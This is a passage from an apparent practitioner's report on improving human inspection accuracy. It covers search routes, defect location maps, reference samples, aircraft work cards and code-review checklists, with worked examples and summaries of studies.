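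The trial's results also do not include false alarms, so some of the gain could come from technicians being readier to write things down. The researchers randomly allocated whole groups of technicians, not individuals, and the trained group had more apprentices. This probably lowered the trained group's detection rate, since apprentices in the control group found fewer defects than full-time technicians. In Hrymak's earlier study of safety inspections in commercial kitchens, detection similarly rose from 33 to 50 per cent after training in a fixed route.

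Factory evidence is harder to interpret because managers change several things at once. An abstract in *Sample records for visual inspection process* describes a factory that introduced a set inspection sequence, switched to templates with less glare, used magnifying glasses less, and stopped visually inspecting components that had an electrical test. Rejection costs and the share of defects at customers' sites both fell, but any of these changes could have been responsible.

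A computer can set the pace of a search as well as the route. *Training for Systematic Search Using a Job Aid*, from 1998, describes a cursor that moved across the screen to guide the inspector's eyes. The researchers used it to find the range of speeds at which people inspected most accurately. Inspectors miss defects if the cursor moves too fast and waste time if it moves too slowly. In *Can we Train Humans to be Systematic Inspectors?*, the cursor traced a systematic path over a simulated item. The researchers randomly divided sixteen people into two groups of eight, so the trial could detect only a very large gain.

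A moving guide can also distract people. In a flight simulator, people trained with a moving gaze point changed their eye movements more than a comparison group did, but they flew worse and detected objects about equally well. A moving guide therefore seems better suited to practice than to regular work, where inspectors have other tasks to do.

### Following an expert's gaze

An expert's eye movements can also show inspectors what route to follow. In *Evaluating Different Display Techniques for Communicating Search Strategy Training*, Mehta and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to show novices, in real time, where an expert was looking while inspecting a virtual aircraft. They compared showing the expert's gaze as a dot, a projected ray, and a trace that gradually faded. The novices improved most with the fading trace. It keeps the last few stops visible, so a novice can probably see the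 order of the search as well as the expert's current position.

Other researchers recorded an expert's scan path in a virtual-reality simulator and used it to train novices, who became more accurate but slower. The novices' eyes rested longer at each stop, and the researchers concluded that they had learned to search more deliberately. As with the technicians, it is unclear whether the route or the extra time improved their accuracy.

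Novice radiographers who saw only an expert's scan path did not become better at finding fractures, possibly because they looked in the right places without recognising what was there. *Training eye movements* (2008) recommends training people to take in what they are looking at as well as advising them where to look. In that study, people who had trained only on where to move their eyes spent significantly longer re-inspecting the centre of the scene when they also got feedback. *Evaluation of strategies to train visual search performance in professional populations* (2019) likewise treats recognising targets and searching for them as separate parts of training. An instructor can teach the route and then use the classified items from earlier training to show what a defect looks like along it.

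An instructor should choose the expert by baseline test rather than years of service, because the lens factory's results showed that long experience does not guarantee accuracy.

### How long a taught strategy lasts

People tend to use a search strategy less over time if it takes effort. In *Explicit strategy instructions boost visual search optimality, but the benefits are short-lived*, Siesel, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told one group of 60 people the best strategy for a search task and left another 60 to work it out themselves. The instructed group's use of the strategy declined significantly over time, while the other group's rose slightly but not significantly. The researchers suspect that people eventually avoid the effort even when they know the strategy is better.

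In *Visual search demands modulate effort investment in optimal strategies*, by contrast, people used the best strategy more often when the search was harder and the strategy helped more. The target was in one of two groups of coloured items, and the best strategy was to search the smaller group first. Inspectors may therefore stop following a fixed search route soonest on easy items, where they see no benefit from it.

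Hrymak and Codd's technicians said they intended to keep using the method but also reported more mental fatigue. The paper appeared before the further tests due after six months and a year. A supervisor can check sooner whether inspectors are still using the method by timing a few inspections each month. If the average time drops back towards its old level, they have probably stopped using it.

### When the advance information is wrong

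Advance information can become wrong when the defect rate changes. In the session of Embrey's fifth experiment without a warning, he told students that the defect rate would be the same as in practice. When the rate fell, they kept inspecting as if it had not changed for the remaining 300 trials. Sims told two people that 2 per cent of the circuit boards would be defective, then secretly raised the rate to 14 per cent halfway through. One of them adjusted within 60 boards, but the other never changed significantly. Two people can't show how common either reaction is, but a manager should not assume that inspectors will notice a change by themselves.

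Inspectors also learn from experience where to expect defects. More than 90 per cent of Hrymak and Codd's control group said that they paid most attention to the parts of the aircraft where they expected defects. Among full-time technicians, those with more years of experience tended to find fewer defects. The correlation was −0.31 in the control group, which was not significant with 24 people, and −0.65 among the 15 in the trained group. It was close to zero in the trained group's next two inspections. The researchers think that experienced technicians were looking where they had found defects in the past, and that the fixed route corrected this habit. Poorer eyesight with age could also explain the initial correlation, but not why it faded so quickly.

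A drawing with marked zones encourages the same habit in everyone, so its value depends on how many defects really lie in the marked zones. Suppose that inspectors without a drawing find 70 per cent of defects everywhere. With one zone marked, they find 85 per cent of the defects inside it, but only 50 per cent of those elsewhere, because they look there less carefully. Out of 100 defects, they will find:

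| Defects that lie in the marked zone | Found in the zone | Found elsewhere | Total found | Share of found defects that came from the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | 10 | 78 | 87% |
| 50 | 42.5 | 25 | 67.5 | 63% |
| 30 | 25.5 | 35 | 60.5 | 42% |

The drawing helps in the first case and does harm in the other two. The break-even share of defects in the zone is the loss outside it divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 20 ÷ (15 + 20), which is about 57 per cent. A zone with a smaller share is not worth marking. If the loss outside were only 5 points, the break-even share would fall to 5 ÷ (15 + 5), or 25 per cent. Keeping inspectors searching carefully outside the zone therefore matters as much as choosing the zone well.

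The last column of the table shows why a manager may not notice the harm. Inspectors find a higher proportion of the defects in the marked zone than elsewhere, so the records overstate the zone's share of all defects. When the true share is 50 per cent, the recorded share is 63 per cent, which is above the break-even point. A manager who updates the drawing from these records will keep using it, even though the team would find more defects without it.

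See and colleagues expect technology to make marking easier. They suggest that augmented reality glasses, which lay graphics over the real object, could take over much of the search. The same calculation would apply to the glasses, and inspectors might trust a bright outline on the object more than a mark on a drawing.

### Building and updating a location map

A location map is a drawing of the item with the high-defect zones marked. A small team can build one from records it already has:

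1. Divide a drawing of the item into zones that every inspector can identify, using edges, seams or panels as boundaries. Between five and fifteen zones will usually be enough, because very small zones collect too few defects to compare.
2. Plot each confirmed defect in its zone, with its type and date. Leave out rejected items that turned out to be good. Include defects that customers, repairers and re-inspectors found, since these show where inspectors have not been looking.
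3. Check that the leading zone really stands out. If 35 of 50 defects lie in one zone, its share is 70 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 83 per cent. With 200 defects the range narrows to between 64 and 76.
4. Ask inspectors to search the whole item first, in a fixed order, and then to take a second look at the marked zones. This adds time, but it keeps the loss elsewhere small. If the item must move on before there is time for a second look, the map needs a much stronger concentration of defects to be worthwhile.
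5. Test the map against a control group before everyone uses it, and compare detection and false alarms inside and outside the marked zones. The detection results supply the real gain and loss for the break-even formula.
6. Keep checking a random sample of items in full. Take the sample before the regular inspection and give it to someone who works without the map and spends equal care on every zone, including the unmarked ones. The shares in this sample are much less distorted than the ordinary records. To distinguish a true share of 80 per cent from the break-even share of 57, the sample has to yield about 32 defects. If 5 per cent of items are defective and the checker finds 70 per cent of the defects, that takes about 900 items, which a small team can spread over several months.
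7. Put a date on the map and withdraw it after any change of supplier, material, tool or design. Tell inspectors about the change on the same day, because Embrey's students did not adjust to a new defect rate without a warning. They can go back to the fixed route without marked zones until the full checks have produced enough new defects to draw another map.

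## Visual standards and reference samples

A location map helps inspectors find a mark, but they still have to decide whether the mark is bad enough to reject. In many workplaces, the limit for rejection exists only in the inspectors' memories. A visual standard is a fixed example or description that inspectors can compare with the item. The simplest kind is a limit sample, a physical item or picture showing the worst condition that is still acceptable. Inspectors reject any item that looks worse than the sample.

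### Judging from memory

An inspector without a sample compares each item with a remembered limit, and memory adds errors of its own. Signal detection theory gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that an inspector would have a d′ of 2.5 with a perfectly steady limit, but the remembered limit wanders from item to item with a standard deviation of s, measured in the same units as d′. The measured sensitivity then falls to

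2.5 ÷ √(1 + s²).

If s is 0.75, d′ falls to 2.0. An inspector with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would then catch 84 per cent of defects instead of 89, and reject 16 per cent of good items instead of 11. Keeping a reference sample within reach should recover much of this loss, although people also make small errors when comparing two objects by eye.

This fits Embrey's view that reference standards mainly affect an inspector's sensitivity, while instructions about what to accept on a particular day set the criterion. But a limit sample can affect both, because it steadies the inspector's limit and also moves it if the inspector has been too strict or too lenient.

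A remembered limit can also drift in one direction. For this reason, Thomas (1962), whose work Embrey reviews, wanted inspectors to have clear examples of both rejects and perfect items. Inspectors sometimes move the limit on purpose. Thomas and Seaborne (1961) studied an inspector who raised or lowered his standards for certain faults in response to the market news his sales manager often brought him. To return to the old limit after a temporary change, an inspector needs something more reliable than memory.

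Reference samples should help most with items close to the limit, where the lens factory's experienced supervisors made most of their wrong decisions. Practice with a printed severity scale gave that factory's recruits no clear advantage over practice from memory, but an aid that does not improve learning may still help people who use it on every item. But at the speed of the lens line, a sample would be useful only if it were right beside the lens.

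### Inspectors working to different limits

Raphael (1942) described a group of fabric inspectors, some of whom rejected 53 per cent of the cloth and others only 13 per cent. According to Embrey, nobody had told some of the inspectors that the specification allowed a tolerance of 3 millimetres.

The uninformed inspectors were presumably the strict ones. If 13 per cent of the cloth should have been rejected, and the strict inspectors rejected all of that and more, about three-quarters of what they rejected was acceptable. Their eyesight may have been excellent, and more practice at spotting flaws would not have helped them. A manager who counted only the flaws each inspector caught might even have rated them the best in the group.

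Inspectors can also disagree because their equipment differs. Froot and Dunkel (1975) described two groups who could not agree on how many defects a batch contained. Their microscopes had the same magnification but differed in resolving power, the ability to show fine detail. Reference samples would not have solved this unless both groups had viewed them through the same kind of microscope.

*Training's the Problem! Or Is It?* (Honar, 1985) describes a microelectronics factory with both problems. In one year it scrapped several million dollars' worth of parts at visual inspection, although many were flawless. Managers thought the inspectors needed more training. Honar, the training manager, joined a task force of engineers that interviewed 48 trainers, inspectors, supervisors and managers and then carried out two studies.

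A skilled operator examined a sample of rejected parts on every type of inspection equipment in the factory. Some defects visible on one machine could not be confirmed on another. In a separate test, the task force asked new and experienced operators to explain key paragraphs of the written specifications. Sixty per cent got them wrong, and so did a third of their trainers. Engineers had written the specifications in technical language, often changed them several times a week, and did not always pass on the changes properly. Yet new inspectors qualified by studying these documents and passing a written test.

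The company then made its equipment more uniform, revised the specifications and retrained its inspectors. At the end of the training, each inspector judged 50 parts, including several with known defects, and all kept their errors within a set limit. Honar reports that the differences caused by equipment almost disappeared. He was less satisfied with the new specifications, which engineers had revised without help from a technical writer. He gives no figures for scrap or detection after the changes, so it is unclear how much the company gained or which change mattered most.

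### Choosing the form of the standard

Purswell and Hoag list several forms a standard can take, including samples of good and defective products, audio-visual presentations, and simple written or tape-recorded descriptions. The best form depends on the defect.

| Form | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit sample (physical item) | Texture, gloss, depth and colour, which inspectors can view under their own lighting | Wears with handling, and each station needs a copy |
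| Annotated photograph | Showing which feature matters, cheaply and at every station | Shows one angle and one kind of lighting, so depth and gloss are hard to judge |
| Overlay (a transparent sheet or screen image with the permitted outline or sizes drawn on it) | Size, shape and position on flat items | Gives wrong answers if the scale or viewing angle changes |
| Written tolerance | Anything that inspectors can measure, such as a 3 mm flaw | Vague for appearance, and inspectors may misread it or not receive it |

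A written tolerance suited Raphael's fabric because anyone with a ruler can apply it. But each reader will imagine a different shade for a phrase such as "slight discolouration", so an inspector checking for that defect needs a piece of discoloured material to look at.

A good standard should also include harmless features that people mistake for defects. Martinek (1965) compared two reference guides for military photo-interpreters, who search aerial photographs for targets. One guide described each target's characteristic features, and the other analysed common mistakes by earlier interpreters. People who used the guide to mistakes reported significantly fewer false targets, with no significant difference in how many real ones they found. Embrey interpreted this as a gain in sensitivity. Powers and colleagues (1973) also found that training with this kind of guide reduced false alarms. A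 factory can apply the idea by placing good items that inspectors have wrongly rejected beside the defects they resemble.

### Generic drawings and pictures of real parts

Charles, Johnson and Fletcher (2015), in *The use of Job Aids for Visual Inspection in Manufacturing and Maintenance*, studied how inspectors at a maintenance facility used their manuals. Two researchers spent ten days there observing and interviewing inspectors on different shifts, including two days checking their findings. The inspectors examined used parts, which were often dirty and always somewhat worn, so they had to tell defects from ordinary wear.

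The manuals included drawings of every type of defect. Inspectors sometimes turned to the drawings when they found something unfamiliar, but generally thought them not very useful because they did not show the particular part being inspected. For example, the generic drawings did not help inspectors identify the distinctive damage known to occur on the edges of some parts. Inspectors relied on experience instead, or asked a colleague. They also rarely used measuring tools. Experienced inspectors in particular judged a defect's depth by comparing it with others they remembered.

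The researchers suggested adding annotated photographs of real defects to the electronic manuals. Citing earlier work, they also warned that people without clear definitions develop personal criteria, which may be wrong and may change over time. The study explains why inspectors ignored one kind of aid, but it did not measure detection or false alarms, so it does not show whether photographs would make their judgments more accurate.

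Photographing every defect on every part would take a long time, so a small team can start with the parts that cause the most disputes and the inspectors who need the most help. Peters and colleagues suggest that the picture-matching test they used with castings staff could identify people who need extra inspection aids.

### Making a reference set

1. Ask the customer, or whoever uses the product, which defects matter. Quality Magazine warns that customers may not know their own limits and advises suppliers to settle them as early as possible in a project. It gives the example of plated parts with water marks that nobody can wipe off. Customers may find it easier to sort a tray of marked parts into acceptable and unacceptable ones than to describe a limit in words.
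2. For each type of defect, collect 20 or 30 items, mostly close to the likely limit. Ask several inspectors and someone who understands the product's use to judge every item separately, before any discussion.
3. Keep some of the items on which everyone agrees as clear examples. Settle the others with evidence where possible, such as a measurement, a test of whether the part works, or the customer's opinion. If there is still doubt, one named person should decide and write down the reason.
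4. Choose two samples for each defect, the worst acceptable item and the mildest reject. The smaller the gap between them, the fewer items will fall in between and leave the inspector guessing. Add some harmless look-alikes.
5. Label every sample with a date, a version number and the viewing conditions, including the lighting, distance and magnification.
6. Keep a master set locked away and put copies at the inspection stations. Every month or so, compare the copies with the master and replace any that have worn or faded. A limit sample that picks up new scratches gradually makes the worst acceptable condition worse, and everyone who uses it becomes more lenient.
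7. When the limit changes, replace every copy on the same day and tell every inspector. Save up small changes and make them together, since inspectors can't keep up with a standard that changes several times a week.

The same items can serve for training and testing. Chaney and Teel trained inspectors of machined parts and photomasks in the 1960s, most often by giving them test items containing typical defects and then telling them their results. The hospital pharmacy described in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* made a library of 41 glass vials to train and qualify the staff who inspect injectable medicines. Thirty-four represented defects from the production area, five were defect-free commercial products, and two were empty. Operators passed if they judged at least 33 of the 41 correctly.

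That pass mark may be too easy to reach. If all 34 vials counted as defective and inspectors only had to accept or reject each vial, someone who rejected every vial would score at least 34 and pass. Separate pass marks for defective and good vials would prevent this, as would a more even mix of the two.

### Calibration meetings

Even with good samples, inspectors may interpret them differently or stop looking at them. McKenzie (1958) discussed a weekly "calibration meeting" to correct drifting standards. Embrey's account of the proposal includes no trial of it, but a study of photo-interpreters offers some support. Cockrell and Sadacca (1971) found that feedback worked better in teams when members searched a photograph independently and discussed their results immediately afterwards. The least able members improved most. Detection rose, but the larger gains were in avoiding false alarms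 and wrong identifications.

A calibration meeting can follow the same pattern. Each inspector judges the same dozen borderline items alone and writes down a verdict before the group compares verdicts. This order matters because, as Embrey points out, a group's consensus may be wrong and social pressure can silence a more accurate member. For the same reason, the group should settle disputes by checking the items against the samples, not by voting. If that doesn't settle a dispute, the item goes to the person responsible for the standard and may become a new sample.

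Between meetings, a supervisor can check whether inspectors' limits are diverging. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) recommends continuous records of the variance between inspectors, and suggests dividing the work into comparable subsamples and assigning them to inspectors at random. Random assignment matters because an inspector who always gets the worst machine's output will naturally reject more.

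Some of the variation in inspectors' rejection rates is due to chance. If 13 per cent of items deserve rejection and each inspector judges 200 items without error, about 95 per cent of the rates will lie between 8 and 18 per cent. A difference between one inspector at 10 per cent and another at 16 would be no cause for concern. A gap like the one in Raphael's group would be obvious within a day.

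### When the whole team is wrong

Inspectors who reject items at similar rates may still be wrong, because they may all be following the same bad standard. Belbin (1957) described a firm whose customers often complained about defects that nobody had told the inspectors to look for, while the inspectors rejected many items for faults that did not matter to customers. As the complaints continued, the inspectors rejected more and more items for the wrong reasons.

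At a hosiery factory, inspectors decided whether each defective garment was a reject or could be mended. The menders were their workmates and earned much more when garments were classified as mendable. Under pressure from the menders, and without a clear standard to point to, the inspectors classified almost every defect as mendable.

A clear but mistaken limit sample can be just as harmful. Suppose the sample for scratches is too lenient, so that 20 of every 100 real defects look no worse than the sample. Inspectors who follow it correctly will accept those 20. If they catch 70 per cent of the other 80, they find 56 defects. A second independent inspection raises the total to about 73, compared with 91 if the sample had been right, and further inspections cannot raise it above 80.

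A test based on the same sample will not reveal the mistake either. The examiner will count the 20 defects as acceptable, so the inspectors' measured detection rate will be 70 per cent when the true rate is 56. The inspectors will also largely agree with one another at the calibration meeting, since everyone is using the same limit.

The evidence has to come from outside the team. A supervisor can take ten items that customers returned and compare each one with the relevant limit sample. If a returned item looks worse than the sample, an inspector made a mistake or the item was damaged later. If it looks no worse, the sample may be too lenient, and the supervisor should ask the customer to look at the sample. If the team has no sample for that kind of defect, it needs one.

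## Checklists, work cards and reading guides

A limit sample only helps an inspector who looks at the part. Inspectors forget steps, skip awkward corners and lose their place after an interruption, and many organisations respond by writing down what to check. People call nearly all such documents checklists, but they differ in what the reader has to do.

A memory list names things that inspectors know how to check but might forget. A work card, which some airlines call a job card, lists the areas to inspect, often in a fixed order and with a space to sign after each. A reading guide, which software teams use to review code and documents, gives the reader a role to play or a question that takes some work to answer.

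| Aid | Example | Search errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory list | "Fuel cap closed?" | Should prevent forgotten checks | Little effect, unless the line states the limit for rejection |
| Work card | "1. Nose. 2. Left wing. 3. Left wheel well." | Should prevent skipped areas | Little effect |
| Reading guide | "You have to test this function. Write the test cases, then note any that would fail." | Should make the reader go through the whole item | May help, because the reader has to work out what the item does before judging it |

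Any of these aids could also do harm if inspectors check the written items and then stop looking.

### How technicians use work cards

In the early 1990s, researchers working for the FAA watched an airline's maintenance staff and asked how they used their work cards. One card covered the A-check, a frequent and fairly light inspection that technicians do outdoors, often in poor conditions. It had 201 items to sign for, all in capital letters. About two-thirds of the technicians did the tasks in a different order from the card, and half signed for everything at the end. Because of wind, darkness and having nowhere to put the card, many inspected the outside of the aircraft from memory.

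A technician who waits until the end to sign every line will discover a forgotten step only by rereading each line and going back to the aircraft. Few people will do that carefully with 201 lines to check and a departure time to meet.

The C-check is a heavier inspection that several people share in a hangar. Of the inspectors, 93 per cent referred to its work card while working, but only 32 per cent signed for each task as they finished it. Nearly all had at some point needed information that the card lacked, and 88 per cent had at least occasionally overlooked a revision to it. The card also used the same drawings for both wings, so inspectors had to reverse them mentally for one side.

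The researchers redesigned both cards. For the A-check, they wrote a short sign-off list with one line per item and a bound booklet with the details for anyone who needed them. They based the task order on the one technicians preferred. They also split each instruction into a verb, the objects to check and the faults to look for. They designed a holder with clips and a reading light. For the C-check, they drew each wing separately, as an inspector would see it from four or five feet away.

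Eight inspectors then used the old C-check card on one wing and the new one on the other, and rated both cards on 14 criteria. The new card scored significantly better on all of them except the amount of information it contained. For overall ease of use, the significance level was below 0.005, which is possible on this test with eight people only if all of them rated the new card higher.

Ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, however. The researchers did not compare how many defects inspectors found with each card, and people may like a clear card without inspecting any better. The ratings do suggest that inspectors are more likely to keep the new card in front of them while they work.

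### Work cards and known problem areas on a Boeing 737

The twelve airline inspectors in the later FAA hangar trial each received a set of work cards, and observers recorded how they used them. Some read a card once and did not look at it again. Others kept it nearby and went back to it at the end to confirm they had done everything. A third group compared the drawings with the structure in front of them and consulted the card throughout. Some inspectors used the cards differently from one task to another.

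After a surprisingly short time, one inspector who usually put the work card aside said he had finished a task. When an observer did not believe him, he went back to the card and saw that he had done the detailed checks but had not inspected the whole area. He returned to the aircraft and reported three more defects.

Another inspector, who used the cards constantly, said that a drawing of a typical crack had led him to look harder at one spot, where he found a real crack. Other parts of the aircraft partly hid it, and only five of the twelve inspectors found it, although the card showed its exact location. The researchers blamed the seven misses partly on poor use of the card. They also warned that each group had too few inspectors for a statistical comparison. The inspectors who read the card closely may simply have been more careful, in which case making the others read it would help less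 than these accounts suggest.

Some drawings on the work cards showed parts from an angle that nobody could see on an assembled aircraft, or left out the structure in front of those parts. The cards were also unclear about the boundaries of the area to inspect. When a card specified the area between two numbered frames, some inspectors included both frames, some inspected only the inner face of each, and some left the frames out. Inspectors working on adjacent areas can therefore both follow their cards and miss a crack on the frame between them, if each leaves that frame out.

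Inspectors who knew the chronic problems of the 737 had a clear advantage. Nine of the twelve inspectors in the study found one pair of cracks, and most of those nine described it as a known problem. They went straight to the place and confirmed the cracks were there. Inspectors who missed expected cracks of this kind had often searched the right area, as their flashlight movements showed, but had not noticed them. Having recently inspected an area made no clear difference, so knowing about the crack probably mattered more than recent practice.

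Knowledge of chronic problems also led to what the researchers called "tunnel vision". One inspector was so sure of a crack in a certain place that he fetched a magnifying glass to find it, and he missed a clearly visible crack, an inch and a half long, only three inches above. The observers saw several similar cases, although there was not always another defect nearby to miss. They still judged that this knowledge does more good than harm. Their trial cannot show how large the benefit or the harm is, because it did not give the knowledge to some inspectors and withhold it from others.

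A card can give a newcomer some of the same knowledge, but only if the newcomer reads it. The inspectors relied first on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and only then on their employers' lists of trouble spots. The service bulletins that manufacturers send to airlines often use background notes and drawings of typical cracks to report cracks found elsewhere. The researchers suspected that these reports made less impression on inspectors than their own experience did.

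### Giving code readers a role

Software teams have tested written aids more thoroughly than airlines have. In a formal code inspection, two or more people read a program separately and then meet to agree on a list of its defects. Many companies give the readers a checklist of questions or let them use their own methods.

Checklists have four weaknesses, according to *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999). Companies build them from past defects or copy them from books, so readers may overlook kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. They often contain too many questions and too little guidance on how to answer them. Readers do not have to write down their reasoning, so nobody else can check it. Every reader also has to check everything, which can swamp people with unnecessary detail.

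Perspective-based reading is meant to fix these problems. Each reader takes the role of someone who will depend on the code, such as a tester, and follows a guide for that role. The reader uses the code to produce something, such as a set of test cases, a description of what a function does, or a diagram of which functions call which others, and then answers the guide's questions about it. A reader who can't work out what result a test should give has probably found a defect or unclear code.

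The researchers compared this method with checklists in one trial and two repetitions, involving 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany who read in teams of two. Teams with role-based guides found more defects than teams with checklists, counting a defect once even if both readers found it. They also spent significantly less time per defect, including meeting time.

The lower cost per defect is the more surprising result, because the researchers expected people with guides to read for at least as long as people with checklists. The number of defects found then has to grow faster than the reading time. For example, if two people with a checklist read for four hours in total and find eight defects, they find one every 30 minutes. If two people with guides need five hours, they must find more than ten defects to do better. The researchers also expected guides to shorten meetings,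 because readers who had worked through the code would have less to explain and would settle false alarms faster. The cost includes the meetings, so a large number of false alarms should have raised it.

A two-person team can improve without either member becoming a better reader. Suppose a program has 20 defects and each reader finds eight. If they find six of the same ones, the team finds ten. If different roles lead them to different parts of the problem and they find only two of the same defects, the team finds 14. The Bosch result may not apply fully to solo reviewers, because they get no benefit from reduced overlap.

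There is some evidence that guides also help individuals. In an experiment at NASA reviewed by Laitenberger and colleagues, individuals using role-based guides found more defects in some requirements documents (descriptions of what a program should do) than those using NASA's own method. Results for other guides have varied. Porter and colleagues found that guides written for particular classes of defect worked better than checklists, but two later experiments with students did not confirm this. In another experiment, students with no guidance found more defects than those with guides based on a program's inputs, outputs and files, though differences in experience may have affected the comparison.

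The Bosch trials were a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers had less control over who did what than they would have had in a randomised trial. They chose this design so they could work with professionals inside a company. Running three trials makes a chance result less likely, but it cannot rule out a bias common to all of them.

### Asking code reviewers to look for security flaws

Most companies have since replaced formal inspections with a lighter process, in which a colleague reads each code change on a screen. *Less is More* (2022) tested whether reviewers in this setting need a checklist or only an instruction. In the study, 150 developers reviewed a 160-line program for registering website users. The program contained two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5,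 an old method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One received no instruction about security. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and given a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items, and the other's had seven chosen to fit this program. Both lists included an item relevant to each flaw, and the software warned people who left items unanswered.

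| Group | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The researchers describe the instructed developers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. Developers without an instruction found 12 per cent of the flaws and those with one found 54 per cent, about four and a half times as many. That is still a very large gain for a sentence or two of instruction.

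Neither checklist added a significant gain to the instruction, but this is weak evidence against checklists because the groups were small. For the weak scrambling method, the difference between the seven-item list and the instruction alone was 7 percentage points in favour of the list, but the true difference could plausibly range from 13 points in favour of the instruction to 28 points in favour of the list.

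The developers' comments help explain the pattern. Those without an instruction often said they had been thinking about other things, such as whether the code was tidy, and three said finding the weak scrambling method wasn't their job. The instruction corrected that. Some developers with a checklist said it had made them look again at the line that wrote to the log, so for them it prevented a search error. But a checklist that draws attention to the right line does not help someone who then misjudges it. Six of those who missed the scrambling flaw said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it, and one had considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice.

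The experiment measured only whether people found the two flaws, not how much harmless code each group criticised. It also can't show whether thinking about security made people miss ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed the other problems from the program. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an earlier experiment in which reviewers who saw a comment pointing out one bug did not overlook bugs of other types as a result. That is somewhat reassuring, but a comment on one line is a much milder prompt than an instruction covering the whole review.

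### Step-by-step lists for code review

A checklist can also guide reviewers through code one part at a time. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested a guided checklist that showed reviewers only the items relevant to each part and took them through the steps in order. They expected this to reduce how much reviewers had to hold in mind at once. Seventy developers each reviewed one small change and two large ones, with the guided checklist, an ordinary checklist or no aid.

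On the small change, reviewers with the guided checklist found more defects. On one of the two large changes, reviewers with the ordinary checklist found more defects and found them faster. Overall, the researchers found no strong link between the aids and performance. Two aids, three changes and two measures gave 12 comparisons, so an occasional significant result could be due to chance. Almost three-quarters of the participants did not regularly review code, and all the groups found few defects, which left little room for differences to show.

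Wurzel Gonçalves told the magazine Horizons that the guided list does not help on complex code because it restricts the reviewer's own approach. This is plausible. The steps probably resemble what a sensible reviewer would do anyway on a small change, but on a large one the reviewer may need to follow a value back and forth between files, which a fixed sequence interrupts.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, reviewers who reported a heavier mental load did better. The researchers suggest that beginners may need to put in that effort to find anything. If so, an aid that makes the review feel easier may not help them.

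A fixed order can also change which defects people find. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which some reviewers read the test code before the main program. They found the same share of defects in the main program and more in the tests. Parts listed first on a card may therefore get more attention, so it makes sense to start with areas that inspectors usually neglect.

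### Why the results differ

One reason is the type of item on the list. A line such as "Does any error message contain personal data?" reminds people of something they already understand. Many developers could recognise MD5 as unsafe without help, and fifteen of those with a checklist said they had already known about the flaw. The others needed the line to name the methods that are no longer safe.

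A checklist's length seems to affect whether people use it properly more than it affects detection. *Less is More* found no clear difference between seven items and 22, but the task was short and the software warned people about unanswered items. Nobody checked the A-check technicians line by line, and half of them signed at the end. The official security list from which the researchers took their items has 78, and a reviewer who had to answer all of them for every change would soon start ticking boxes without looking.

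A checklist also has to match the defects that occur. The two checklists in *Less is More* were close to ideal because the researchers knew which flaws they had put in the code. A real team has to guess from past defects, so its list may miss new kinds. Role-based guides depend less on this guess, since a person writing test cases can find a defect that nobody has listed. That may be one reason guides did better than checklists at Bosch.

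Finally, a list does harm if inspectors stop looking when they reach the end of it. Managers sometimes encourage this. Several inspectors in the FAA hangar trial said that supervisors had questioned them for reporting defects outside the area on their card, and being questioned even once probably makes an inspector keep to the card.

The break-even calculation for marked zones also works for lists. Suppose inspectors without a list find 60 per cent of all defects. With one, they find 75 per cent of the listed kinds but only 50 per cent of the others. If 60 per cent of defects are of listed kinds, overall detection rises to 65 per cent. If only 25 per cent are, it falls to about 56 per cent. The list breaks even when 40 per cent of defects are of listed kinds. As with the zones, inspection records will make the list look better than it is.

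### Writing and testing a list

1. Start from misses. Collect defects that customers, repairers or re-inspectors found after the inspector had accepted the item, and ask why the inspector missed each one. If the inspector forgot to check, put the item on a memory list. If the inspector skipped the area, put the area on a work card. If the inspector saw the defect and accepted it, improve the reference samples instead.
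2. Try a single sentence first. In *Less is More*, nearly all the gain came from telling people what kind of problem to look for. If a sentence at the top of the job does as well as a list, the team avoids the work of maintaining the list.
3. Write each line as a verb, the objects to check and the faults to look for, with no more than two or three related actions. Leave out anything that does not apply to the item. A list should fit on one page. If it can't, follow the FAA design and put the details in a separate booklet.
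4. Draw each part as the inspector will see it, with separate drawings for left and right. For every area, say whether the boundary itself belongs to it.
5. Arrange the lines in the order in which people move around the item, and ask for a signature after each area. One signature per area is easier to give honestly than 20 and still comes soon enough for the inspector to go back.
6. For complicated items, ask inspectors to look over the whole item in their own way first and use the list as a final check. The FAA researchers recommended at least this much use of the card. End the list with an instruction to report anything unusual that it does not mention, and make sure that supervisors welcome such reports.
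7. If two people inspect the same item, give them different roles or lists so that their findings overlap less.
8. Test the list before everyone uses it, by comparing a group that has it with a group that does not. About half of the known defects in the test should be of kinds that the list leaves out. Record detection of listed and unlisted defects separately, along with false alarms and time. If the group with the list takes much longer, repeat the comparison with equal time.
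9. Give the unlisted defects enough weight in the test. To notice a fall in their detection from 60 to 40 per cent, each group needs about 94 judgements of unlisted defects if all the judgements are independent. With eight such defects per inspector, and inspectors who differ as much as those in the FAA trial, that becomes about 147 judgements, or 19 inspectors in each group. A smaller team can have every inspector work with the list on one batch and without it on another of similar difficulty, with half of them starting each way.
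10. Drop or rewrite the list if detection of unlisted defects falls by more than the gain on listed ones can repay. A line that nobody has answered "yes" to in a year is also a candidate for removal, unless the defect is dangerous.
11. Check how people use it. Signatures that all carry the same time show that inspectors are filling in the list afterwards. When a line changes, tell each inspector directly, because most of the C-check inspectors had missed at least one revision to their card.

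## Keeping the gain: refresher training and planted test items

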